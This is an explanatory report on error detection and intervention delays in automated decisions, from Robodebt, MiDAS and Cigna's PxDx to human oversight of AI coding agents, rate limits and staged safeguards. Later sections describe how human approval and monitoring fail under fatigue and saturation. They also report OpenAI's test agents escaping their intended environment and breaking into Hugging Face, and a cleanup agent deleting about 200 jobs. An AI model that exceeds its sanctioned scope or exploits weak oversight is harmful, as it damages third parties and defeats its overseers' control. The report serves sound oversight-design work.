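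| Share of decisions wrong | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Work at half an hour each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 15 hours |
| 1% | 299 | 150 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,500 hours |

A sample identifies few of the people harmed. If 1 per cent of 100,000 decisions are wrong, the office has wronged 1,000 people, and 300 checks will find about three of them. Finding three errors in 300 checks also leaves the error rate uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.9 per cent, or about 200 to 2,900 people.

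To find the rest, auditors have to work out why those three decisions were wrong and search the log for similar cases. Suppose all the errors affect seasonal workers, who make up 2 per cent of cases, and half of the decisions about them are wrong. A random sample of 300 cases would include about six seasonal workers and about three errors. If auditors suspect a pattern and check 300 seasonal workers' cases instead, they can expect about 150 errors.

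These calculations assume that auditors recognise every error they see. If they miss half, their chance of finding at least one falls from 95 to 78 per cent. If they only check whether the software followed its rule, they will miss every error that the rule itself causes, such as those in Australia's Robodebt scheme.

### Robodebt: a year's pay divided by 26

Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and looked for people who had under-reported their wages while receiving benefits. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes how it worked. Software took a person's annual pay from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services asked the person to prove that they had reported correctly. If the person did not, the department demanded repayment.

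For example, a person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while on benefits. Their annual pay is A$26,000, so the software assigns A$1,000 to every fortnight, and they appear to have hidden A$13,000. To disprove this they need payslips, which could date from as far back as the 2010–11 tax year, the earliest the scheme covered.

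Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records was only a reason for staff to look at a file. They examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve an overpayment. An officer contacted the person and, if that did not settle it, obtained detailed pay records from the employer, which replaced an average with the real figures.

Staff had therefore handled about 385 cases a week. By the weeks before Christmas 2016, the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. That was as many as staff had once examined in a year, but still only two a minute around the clock, half the pace of the retailer's refund agent. The Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme considered the removal of people "a key factor in the harm it did", as quoted in CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*.

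### Warnings before the first notice

The dates below come from the National Anti-Corruption Commission and from APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2014 | Lawyers advise the Department of Social Services that averaging may not comply with social security law |
| March 2015 | A Cabinet committee approves the scheme from a proposal that discloses neither the averaging nor the legal problem |
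| End of 2016 | The scheme attracts heavy public criticism |
| January 2017 | The Department of Human Services pauses the scheme to improve it |
| April 2017 | The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, finds the scheme lawful, and it resumes |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging break social security law |
| November 2019 | The government announces that it will no longer raise debts solely from averaged income |

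Lawyers had identified the fault before the department sent its first notice, so the detection delay was effectively zero. Nearly all of the harm accumulated during the intervention delay, which lasted more than four years. The main causes were an unlawful rule and officials who ignored or concealed warnings about it, though the speed of automated decisions increased the number of people affected.

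According to Australian Government figures, the department carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017 and 928,751 afterwards, under two later versions of the scheme. If it had stopped the scheme permanently in January 2017 instead of restarting it after the pause, about four-fifths of the reviews would not have happened, although not every review led to a debt.

The Ombudsman was independent but relied on the departments for evidence. The Royal Commission found that officials gave the Ombudsman the 2014 legal advice and falsely explained that the scheme had since changed. It also found that they withheld the instructions to the lawyers, which would have shown that the advice concerned essentially the same scheme. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman and that another had misled colleagues preparing the Cabinet proposal. It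 found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

Appeals did not stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected averaging in many cases while the scheme continued. As with the Colombian cartoon on Facebook, each successful appeal corrected one decision but left the rule in place. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments identify tribunal rulings with wider legal significance and bring them to senior officials' attention.

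Staff also had reason to keep quiet. A later inquiry found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times, SBS reports. The breaches included creating a culture that prevented people from raising problems properly.

### What the government repaid

The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, about A$2,000 each, according to AAP's *Government agrees to robodebt inquiry recommendations*. Other counts are higher because they include people who did not pay. Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report* gives 443,000 people with debts totalling A$1.7 billion, and Information Age's *Crude and cruel* gives 526,000 who received debt notices.

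The government cancelled debts based on averaging and promised to repay what it had collected on them. In late 2022, about 400,000 people also received compensation through a class action, but Money magazine reports that 54 per cent got less than A$300 and a quarter less than A$50. The scheme was meant to save money but cost the government A$565 million, according to AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023).

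Refunds could not repair all the harm. People had taken out loans or drawn on their retirement savings to pay debts they did not owe. The Royal Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. In the loss formula, the recoverable share u is zero for a death, though it may be close to 1 for the money.

### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to decide whether people qualified for benefits and whether they had committed fraud. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the agency accused innocent people and fined them tens of thousands of dollars. Officials could have found this serious problem with a few hours of checking. In autumn 2015, the agency said that employees would start double-checking the system's findings.

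The state's Auditor General reported in April 2016 that the agency needed to explain its accusations better. People who do not know why an agency has accused them cannot tell which fact to dispute.

In May 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was still reviewing about 28,000 fraud findings from 2013 to 2015. It had reversed 47.5 per cent of those it had reviewed that year, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). At that rate, about 13,300 of the 28,000 findings would be wrong. The true total could be higher or lower, because the cases reviewed so far may not have been typical and the agency was judging its own work. It expected to finish by the end of July 2017, roughly four years after the earliest findings.

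With an error rate of 47.5 per cent, a random sample of five cases has a 96 per cent chance of containing at least one error. The agency could therefore have discovered the problem in 2013 by having a qualified person review five cases, which would have taken two and a half hours at half an hour each.

Michigan Capitol Confidential reports that a later state audit found errors in the opposite direction. The agency had set penalties too low about half the time and may have missed $840 million. In 21 of 25 sampled cases (84 per cent), it had imposed the wrong penalty or none at all. If the auditors chose those cases at random, the true share was probably between 64 and 95 per cent, so 25 checks were enough to show that the fault was widespread. The auditors found that the agency had programmed MiDAS incorrectly.

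### Seconds per claim at Cigna

Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, has doctors sign its automated denials, but patients dispute whether those doctors review anything. Cigna's PxDx system, short for "procedure to diagnosis", checks whether the code for a test or treatment matches an approved diagnosis. The company pays matching claims automatically and sends the rest to a medical director, a company doctor who can approve the denial.

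ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim, according to internal documents, or 100 hours in total. At three minutes per claim, the work would have taken 15,000 hours, or about 45 doctors working full time for those two months. The former executive who developed the system said that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims and that checking each one by hand would be inefficient.

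Cigna (2023) objected that media reports had misrepresented a process meant to speed up payments to doctors. In a fuller reply, Cigna says it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, after the patient has had them, and automatically pays 94 per cent of the claims. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and those in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for it. Cigna also says the system only matches codes and involves no algorithms or AI. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), and argues that its doctors can work efficiently because its coverage policies already incorporate the medical evidence.

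A mismatch between two codes does not prove that a test was unnecessary, though Cigna has a point that spotting one does not take three minutes. ProPublica describes a patient whose doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency and ordered a $350 blood test, which confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay and rejected his first appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An independent reviewer overturned the decision seven months after the test. The mismatch was a reason to look at the file, as mismatches were in Australia's old manual process.

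Cigna expected only 5 per cent of patients to appeal against PxDx denials, which would leave 285,000 of 300,000 denials unexamined. Independent doctors could check a random 300 of these in 150 hours, at half an hour each. That is one and a half times as long as Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on all 300,000, but it would give a direct estimate of how many denials were wrong, which the 1.2 seconds per denial and the 94 per cent approval rate do not.

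Even doctors who open the file may lack time to find mistakes. In Rucker and Armstrong's *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (2024), Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, says her managers pushed her to work faster while she was catching errors such as the wrong name or body part. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation.

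Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed their claim for the denied benefits, but allowed some of them to pursue claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and broken state competition law. Under the insurance plans, a medical director was supposed to decide whether care was necessary. The judge wrote that Cigna's reading of the plans would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", according to Courthouse News. At that stage the court had to assume the patients' allegations were true, so it did not find that Cigna's doctors had failed to review the claims.

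The case also shows how hard it is for patients to learn which process denied their claims. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Cigna presented evidence that it had no PxDx denial letters for them, and the plaintiffs had nothing to contradict this.

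By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent all affected patients as a class. The court had scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027, nearly six years after the denials the journalists examined.

### Modest rates and very long delays

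Knight Capital's software traded about 180,000 times as fast as Robodebt carried out reviews, but Robodebt ran about 50,000 times as long, so the totals were much closer, at 4 million trades and 1.15 million reviews. The 28,000 fraud findings in Michigan come to fewer than 300 a week, even if the agency made them all within two years.

Even at these speeds, a system can exceed the delay threshold. Suppose a government will tolerate 1,000 wrong debt notices from a single fault, and one notice in ten is wrong. If officials need 229 weeks to stop the scheme, roughly as long as Robodebt lasted, the highest safe rate is about 44 notices a week. Australia's staff had examined nearly nine times as many files a week by hand. Slowing Robodebt to that rate would have limited the number of victims, but the scheme would still have been unlawful.

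Robodebt's errors also brought in money, so they would have looked like success in a budget report. Cigna estimated in 2014 that adding a nerve test to PxDx would lead to 17,800 more denials a year and save about $2.4 million, according to ProPublica. Cigna says such savings go to its clients and customers, but a wrong denial still appears in the accounts as a saving. An organisation therefore cannot rely on its financial results to detect this kind of error.

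The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Australia consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. It also called for agencies to publish their algorithms for expert scrutiny and to have a legal duty to help the Ombudsman. By March 2026 the government had carried out the recommendations on dealing with the Ombudsman, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. But nothing had changed on the audit body or a legal framework for automation, according to an April 2026 opinion article in The New Daily. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, argues that the reforms better protect individual rights and might help against systemic harm, but do little about its deeper causes.

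The New Daily also describes newer Australian programmes in which a reviewer can only order another assessment, and the system then decides again. This can correct a mistake in a person's data, but it will repeat the error if the rule is wrong, as it was in Robodebt.

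## AI agents at work: approvals, alerts and the time to intervene

Australian officials had more than four years to stop Robodebt, but someone supervising an AI agent may have only seconds to stop an action before it takes effect, and may face hundreds of actions a day. Most of the evidence on how people manage this comes from software development, where agents write code, run commands and change files.

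### Three ways to oversee an agent

A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, watch the agent and interrupt when something looks wrong, or review the work afterwards. Suppose a coding agent takes 300 actions a day and a developer needs 20 seconds to judge each one. Approving them all takes 100 minutes a day, spread over 300 interruptions, and the agent has to wait whenever the developer is away.

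Watching the agent requires no separate decisions, but it occupies the developer for as long as the agent runs. It also works only if the developer can react before the harm is complete, which is impossible when a command deletes files in one second. A review at the end of the day might take half an hour, but by then a mistake from 9 a.m. has gone uncorrected all day, and the agent may have built other work on it.

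*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) sets a standard for all three methods. A person is a meaningful control only if they receive the right evidence before the change that matters, have a basis for judgement independent of the agent, and have the power to stop the agent.

Developers seem to do little monitoring while agents are running. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that review afterwards was the most visible form of oversight among the developers they studied. Much of the remaining effort went into restricting the agent's settings or agreeing a plan with it before it started. Gaube and colleagues describe a slower kind of review, which they call systemic oversight, in which developers look at results from many tasks over days or weeks, then retrain or redesign the system. This can prevent later harm, but it comes too late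 for the cases already in the data.

### How people supervise a coding agent

The most detailed usage figures come from Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models and the coding agent Claude Code. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions up to early 2026. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures from summer 2026. A "turn" in the table is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

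| Measure | Published | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a turn | February | About 45 seconds |
| Length exceeded by one turn in a thousand | February | Rose from under 25 to over 45 minutes in about three months |
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | February | About 20% for new users, over 40% after 750 sessions |
| Turns that the user interrupts | February | About 5% for new users, 9% for experienced ones |
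| Permission requests that users approve | August | 97% |
| Plans that users reject | August | 39% |
| Sessions that start with permission requests switched off | August | 25% |

Experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but many interruptions have little to do with safety. About 32 per cent supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17 per cent occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also do not show whether anybody was watching during the 91 per cent of turns that experienced users did not interrupt.

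The agent initiates some pauses itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Such a pause helps only if the agent is uncertain when it is about to make a mistake.

Users also remove approval gates by writing standing permissions. In June 2026, according to Anthropic, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. About 5 per cent allowed every command. Another 43 per cent had rules for programming languages that had much the same effect, because a program in one of these languages can run almost any other command. Users may believe they have exempted one harmless tool when they have in effect removed the approval gate.

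In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement. Claude classified the actions, and Anthropic could not see every safeguard its customers used. The sample also gives more weight to agents that take many small steps, such as repeated file edits, so the share of tasks that include an irreversible action is probably much higher than 0.8 per cent.

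At that rate, the developer's agent would take two or three irreversible actions among its 300 a day. Spending three minutes on each of them would take the developer less than a tenth of the time needed to approve all 300, but a person or program has to recognise them beforehand.

### What approval catches

Most requests are probably safe, so a 97 per cent approval rate does not prove that people review carelessly. The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier figure of 93 per cent. Finding out what people miss requires showing them an action they should refuse.

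Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would refuse a dangerous request while working with Claude Code in an artificial environment. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

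Anthropic compared them with "auto mode", in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent, however long the session had lasted. People caught only six of the commands it missed, so using both would have stopped 943 and let 110 through.

The testers were not protecting their own work, so they may have cared less than a developer would. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because customers dislike interruptions. But neither point easily explains a gap of 75 percentage points. Weaker evidence from real use also favours auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per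 cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. In this mode, when a classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another route or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

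### Oversight saturation

The testers each supervised one agent. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) explains that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel. In a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid and colleagues treat the resulting oversight saturation, in which review can no longer keep up, as a distinct failure of systems with several agents.

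If each agent asks for approval once a minute and the developer needs 20 seconds to judge a request, three agents fill all of the developer's time. With six agents, the developer must either spend only ten seconds on each request or leave half of them waiting. The developer may choose to hurry, because idle agents are conspicuous and irritating, while a hurried approval leaves the same record as a careful one. Every action can therefore have a person's approval in the log even when the developer has too little time to judge the requests properly.

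A review team can become saturated much faster than an organisation can respond. A developer can start three more agents in a minute, and some agents can start others, but training another reviewer takes weeks or months. Reid and colleagues mention a related failure in which messages between agents drift until people can no longer follow them. Each review would then take longer, so the team could become saturated even if the number of requests stayed the same.

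The patent examiners described earlier did somewhat worse as they had less time. The success rate of Anthropic's testers started low and fell by about two-thirds over a session, although nobody had reduced the time they could take. An organisation therefore has to track how many requests each person has already handled, as well as how many arrive per hour.

### Sending fewer actions to a tiring reviewer

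In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan models how many actions a system should send to such a reviewer. A program called a guard gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the guard "escalates" the rest to a person. The reviewer's reliability depends on how many actions they have already examined:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

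Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and C is the number they can do before tiring. Turan sets the slope at 0.02 and the minimum value of r, r_min, at 0.2. If C is 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers r by two percentage points, to 60 per cent at the 45th review and 20 per cent at the 65th, after which it stays constant.

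Turan applied the model to 125 possible actions by a coding agent, 83 of which he had labelled as actions that should be blocked or need approval. He then varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Best share to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
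|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating a safe action has no direct benefit and tires the reviewer before the next dangerous one arrives. But if the guard escalates too few actions, dangerous ones run without review. Because the guard cannot reliably tell safe actions from dangerous ones, the best escalation rate lies between too many and too few. If reviewers never tired, the guard would do best by sending them almost every action.

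The result follows from a fatigue curve that Turan assumed rather than measured. No human reviewers took part. Even the test of whether people agree about risk used a language model instructed to play three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strictly compliant. The cautious reviewer labelled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labelled 87 safe. Turan presents the fatigue model as a reason to study real people.

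Anthropic's experiment partly tests the model. Its testers got worse with each batch of requests, as the model assumes, but they started at about 17 per cent rather than 100. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so actual losses would be higher than those in the table.

The rates of 64 to 72 per cent do not carry over to ordinary work either. Turan chose hard cases, and two-thirds of the actions in his test were dangerous. A guard that escalated two-thirds of a normal day's commands would mostly send the reviewer harmless ones. The comparison between adding reviewer capacity and tuning the threshold is more useful. When the guard escalates everything, raising the reviewer's capacity from 25 to 50 cuts the share of dangerous actions that get through from 57 to 39 per cent. Choosing the best threshold, with capacity still at 25, cuts it to 42 per cent. Sharing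 the work between two fresh reviewers might therefore help at least as much as careful tuning, and an organisation can do both.

### Careful checks that miss the fault

Tiredness is only part of the problem, because people also miss faults when they have time and are actively checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people each to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the provided tests in two, and passed those tests but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the tests covered only basic functions.

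Participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks in the first round and, after seeing their results, in 18 of 35 in the second. They were confident whether or not they fixed it, and in 34 of the 43 tasks where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not reveal the error, and neither would asking the agent to check its work. To find it, the participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero.

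Participants went beyond the required tests in 65 of the 71 tasks with a hidden defect. They examined a risk connected with the task's requirements in 40 tasks and produced a result that exposed the defect in 35. In five of those 35, they did not recognise what the result meant, and in another four they saw the defect but did not fix it. Counting approvals, test runs or messages to the agent would therefore greatly overstate how well people supervised it.

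Participants who fixed the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 for those who did not. Some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair, so the study does not show that five more minutes of checking would have been enough. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of the defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, but experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

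A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. If the effect is real, an alert briefly makes reviewers more attentive, so they should check the agent's other recent work straight away.

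Agents are no better at using such evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examined 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems. In 72 per cent of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. The first error typically came about a fifth of the way through the run, and the failure became visible much later. A person watching would often have had time to intervene if they could tell which line in a long record mattered. An AI model annotated the runs and may have missed or misread some of the evidence.

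### OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not intended the agents to reach the outside world. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises Hugging Face's later reconstruction.

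| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unexpected activity. On-call staff trace it to a test and advise that stopping the test is not required |
| 5 July | After a second alert, OpenAI finds that agents have compromised an internal system and takes it offline |
| 7 July | The tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents gain access to the internet |
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
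| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last action, after Hugging Face's security team cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects it to Hugging Face, informs the company and begins containment |

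Accounts differ on when the attack began because they define its start differently. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, dates the concerted attack from 11 July, when about 700 agents were taking part. It found that activity was already winding down on 12 July because many of the agents' runs had ended, for reasons it could not determine.

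Detection took OpenAI 11 days, counting from 8 July, and it needed another day to understand what it had found. The attack on Hugging Face began and ended within that time. Nobody at OpenAI stopped it, because OpenAI did not connect its own agents with the attack until seven days after the last action.

The 27 June alert reached people who investigated and correctly identified the source, but they decided not to stop the test. Correction failed at the decision, as it had at Knight Capital when staff looked for a cause while trading continued. OpenAI concedes in hindsight that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Stopping the test might not have prevented the later attack, though, since OpenAI did take a system offline on 5 July but restarted its tests two days later.

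Hugging Face noticed sooner, but the agents had already spread through its systems over a weekend. It has since changed its alerts so that serious ones page staff within minutes on any day of the week.

The incident also showed that an organisation able to notice a problem may not be able to stop it. Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation can control a system of agents only if it governs all of them. Hugging Face could cut the agents off from its own network, but it could not shut them down or warn whoever was running them. OpenAI could have shut them down at any time.

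The agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, most of which failed, according to Fortune (2026). Over the four and a half days in Hugging Face's reconstruction, they averaged fewer than three actions a minute, slower than the small retailer's refund agent, although most of the activity fell on a single day. At a minute per action, one person would have needed 293 hours to read the log afterwards. Hugging Face used AI agents to analyse the log and finished in hours what it says would usually take days.

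### Permission in advance, audit afterwards

If people approve badly under pressure and notice problems too late when monitoring, an organisation can have them decide earlier, when there is less pressure. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Mohamed Ghanem proposes a pre-authorised "action envelope", in which an accountable person decides beforehand which kinds of action the system may take and within what limits. Each of these actions must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. The system takes them at machine speed, and people audit them later. Any other action needs approval first, and the system cannot take it at all if it is too urgent to wait.

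Ghanem's examples come from computer security, such as isolating a computer that is sending out stolen data. Waiting for approval would let the theft continue, while isolating a healthy computer by mistake would make someone lose an hour's work. The method suits cases like this, in which delay is harmful and a wrong action is easy to undo.

The larger retailer could do the same by letting its agent decide ordinary refunds without approval. If the agent handled 2,000 refunds an hour and a fault made a fifth of them wrong, staff would have 75 minutes to notice the fault and stop the agent before losses passed £15,000. They could check 14 of the latest refunds every half hour. With that fault, each sample would have about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one wrong refund. At three minutes a refund, four people would finish a sample in 12 minutes. If stopping the agent took another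 half hour, it would normally be stopped within 72 minutes of the fault starting. The checks would take 84 minutes of staff time an hour, compared with 100 hours for approving every refund.

The main objection is that this moves the mistakes from approving actions to setting limits. A manager who sets a limit wrongly lets through every action of that kind until an audit finds the mistake, whereas a developer who wrongly approves a command lets through only one. A sensible limit on the amount would have allowed all the wrong refunds in the retailer's case. Many Claude Code users have already made this kind of mistake by writing rules that allowed far more than the one tool they named. Auto mode now ignores the broadest of these rules.

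Ghanem accepts part of the objection. An automated check can test whether an action follows a rule, but not whether the rule is what the organisation needs, so a named person has to own the limits and be able to halt the system. That person at least has time to think, consult colleagues and try out the rule on past cases. Claude Code's users rejected 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of individual requests, which suggests that people examine a few large decisions more closely than many small ones. The comparison is imperfect because people may reject a plan out of preference, not because it is dangerous.

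It is less clear who is responsible for an agent's limits when a supplier writes them. Anthropic sets the default rules for auto mode, and its customers can add their own prohibitions. Anthropic cannot know, for example, that a company keeps its only copy of last year's accounts in a folder labelled "temp". Someone at the company has to prohibit agents from deleting that folder before one does, because a later audit cannot recover the accounts.

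## Rate limits, staged release and automatic halts

Software can limit the damage from a fault that nobody has noticed yet, if someone has set the safeguards in advance. A rate limit caps how many actions a system may take in a period. A staged release applies a change to only a small share of cases until it has run for a while without trouble. An automatic halt stops activity when a measured quantity, such as a price, crosses a set level.

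### An allowance that refills

Many rate limits use a method called the token bucket. The bucket holds up to b tokens and gains new ones at a steady rate of ρ an hour. Each action uses one token, which here means a permit, not a unit of text processed by a language model. When the bucket is empty, the next action has to wait, fail or go to a person. A full bucket gains no more tokens, so a system cannot save up a quiet week's allowance and use it in one burst.

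In any period, the system can use at most a full bucket plus the tokens that arrive during the period:

most actions in time T = b + ρT

Each refund that the larger retailer's agent decided during the fault cost £6 on average, according to the loss formula. The £15,000 tolerance therefore covers 2,500 refunds over the 4.5 hours that staff needed to stop the agent. An allowance with b = 250 and ρ = 500 per hour permits exactly that many (250 + 500 × 4.5 = 2,500).

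Suppose the bucket is full when the fault begins and the agent is deciding its usual 2,000 refunds an hour. It uses tokens four times as fast as new ones arrive, so the bucket is empty after ten minutes and 333 refunds. After that, the agent can decide only 500 an hour.

Other combinations also allow 2,500 refunds in 4.5 hours, but they lead to different losses if staff react faster or slower than expected.

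| Burst size b | Refill rate ρ, per hour | Loss after 1 hour | Loss after 4.5 hours | Loss after 9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 550 | £3,450 | £15,000 | £29,850 |
| 250 | 500 | £4,500 | £15,000 | £28,500 |
| 1,150 | 300 | £8,700 | £15,000 | £23,100 |

A large bucket suits a shop whose complaints arrive in waves, but it lets a fault do more damage early on. A simple cap of 500 refunds per clock hour has a similar weakness, because an agent could pay 500 at 1:59 and another 500 at 2:00.

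The limit also applies when nothing is wrong. If customers make 2,000 requests an hour and the agent may decide 500, the other 1,500 have to wait or go to staff, and reviewing them all would take 75 staff hours every hour. The retailer would do better to shorten the time staff take to stop a fault. If they could do it within an hour, b = 500 and ρ = 2,000 would keep the loss within £15,000 with the agent running at full speed. The retailer could also limit only the riskier refunds, such as those for a whole order. If there are normally 100 of these an hour, a limit of 150 would rarely delay an honest customer.

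*AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, recommends separate spending limits for each cycle of an agent's reasoning, each task and each day. A limit per cycle catches a runaway loop, while a daily limit catches heavy use that continues for hours. AWS advises slowing agents when overall use is high and cutting off individual runaway sessions. It also recommends enforcing the limits outside the agent, so that nobody can persuade the agent to ignore them.

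### Two hundred workloads in 90 seconds

Sachin Malhotra, who works on Anthropic's systems for testing and merging code, described a cleanup agent in the conference talk *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (2026). The agent was meant to delete unneeded computing jobs, but one step in its selection process returned nothing, which removed the filter and made the selection match every job. It deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting the work of roughly 20 engineers. Some were long-running AI training jobs, and some of those may not have saved their progress.

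The agent was using its human operator's credentials, so it did only what the operator had permission to do. It deleted a job about every half second. Even if someone had noticed after ten seconds and stopped it ten seconds later, it would have deleted more than 40 jobs.

For a fault this fast, the loss depends almost entirely on the burst size. With a burst size of b = 20 and a refill rate of ρ = 20 tokens an hour, the bucket gains only half a token in 90 seconds, so the limit would have stopped the agent after 20 deletions.

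A neighbouring team responded with a check that caps deletions at a fixed number per hour. The cap applies separately to each kind of resource in each namespace, a division of the system that might belong to one engineer or team. People can bypass the cap in exceptional cases, but the bypass does not work inside an agent's session, so the agent must ask a person to run the command. Malhotra says a rate limit would have stopped the deletions after a few tens of jobs, but that depends on the number chosen. If the 200 jobs were spread evenly over 20 namespaces, a cap of ten in each would have allowed every deletion, while a cap of two would have stopped the agent at 40.

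Malhotra prefers limiting an agent's deletions to banning them. An agent that is never allowed to delete anything will eventually need to, and a person will then have to do it for the agent. With a deletion allowance that refills, the agent can do routine cleanup without anyone's approval.

The team also monitors the combined effect of an agent's actions. One of its agents investigates failed tests, and an alert pages the engineer on call if the agent opens far more investigations per hour than usual. When the alert fired one morning, each investigation looked reasonable because a job had failed, but dozens of the failures came from a single infrastructure fault. The team added an instruction to look for a shared cause first, and the agent opened fewer redundant investigations when the pattern returned. Malhotra reports that such written instructions work about 80 per cent of the time, which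 may be enough to prevent wasted effort but is too unreliable to prevent mass deletion.

To decide how much freedom an agent should have, Malhotra uses an "undo test" with two parts:

- Can the agent restore the previous state by itself?
- How bad would the effects be if it got the action wrong?

If the agent can undo the action and the possible damage is acceptable, the system logs the action and lets it proceed. Otherwise, someone else must approve it. The cleanup agent fails this test because it cannot restore another engineer's running job.

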